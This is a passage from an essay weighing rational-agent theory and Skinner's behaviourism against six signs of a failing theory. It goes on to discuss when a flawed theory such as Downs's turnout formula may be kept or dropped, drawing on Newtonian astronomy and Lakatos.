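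The other way is to search for failures deliberately. Liang and Fudenberg trained an algorithm to predict in which games their simple model would do badly. They then had people play new games that the algorithm had picked out, and the model did badly, as predicted.

### Both theories against the six signs

| Sign | Rational-agent theory | Skinner's behaviourism | Does the verdict depend on the use? |
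|---|---|---|---|
| Errors too large | Yes for turnout and unfamiliar games; no for the total gains in many markets | Yes for speech; no for pecking on a schedule | Yes, for both theories |
| Errors systematic | Yes, as with small chances of a prize | Yes, as with instinctive drift | Yes for rational-agent theory, since advisers expect people to make mistakes |
| Added detail doesn't help | No: probability weights help with gambles, and thinking costs help with estimates | No for conditioning, but what helped was expectation, which Skinner left out | Yes: detail can improve one kind of forecast and not another |
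| Equally flexible rival does better | Yes for valuing gambles; not shown for the theory as a whole | Probably, for conditioning: Rescorla and Wagner's short equation predicts blocking | Yes: a better forecast of choices is not a better standard for them |
| Limits found afterwards | Often, as with turnout | Often, as with differences between species | No |
| Repairs predict nothing new | Mixed: the duty term predicts little, risk aversion in games a good deal | Mixed: calling any pleasure a reinforcement predicts little, Premack's rule a good deal | No |

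The verdicts in the last two rows don't depend on what the theory is used for, because they concern how its supporters respond to problems with it. A financial adviser has as much reason as a forecaster to distrust a theory whose limits keep coming as a surprise.

In most of the clear failures in the table, someone extended a theory from one kind of problem to another without checking that it still applied, as Skinner did with language and Downs did with elections.

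### Dropping a theory without a replacement

Herrnstein reports that some rational choice theorists admit their theory is wrong but see no good reason to give up something so elegant until a better theory exists. Chong's reply to Green and Shapiro relies on the same principle.

The history of astronomy gives the principle some support. For more than half a century, astronomers kept using Newton's theory although they knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than the theory predicted. The discrepancy was 43 seconds of arc a century, or about an eightieth of a degree, and the theory worked extremely well for almost everything else. If astronomers had given it up in 1859, they would have lost all those accurate predictions and gained nothing.

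A forecaster is in a different position, because she can always fall back on a simple rule. Someone deciding how many ballot papers to print should ignore Downs's formula and assume that turnout will be the same as last time, which is far more accurate. She can do this without understanding why people vote. But a forecaster should check that the simple rule is better. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* reports that prospect theory with its parameters drawn at random from the whole permitted range did worse, on average, than guessing the midpoint between a gamble's two prizes. However, averaging the predictions from many such draws removed 81% of the midpoint rule's avoidable error. So even a forecaster who knew nothing about the right parameters could have used the theory to predict much better than the midpoint rule did.

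Researchers who want to understand turnout need a theory to work on, and they can develop one without trusting its forecasts. Lakatos thought it reasonable to keep working on a degenerating programme if its supporters admitted how badly it was doing, because such programmes sometimes recover. On that view, political scientists were entitled to keep working with Downs's formula after 1957, but not to call the duty term a success until it had predicted something new.
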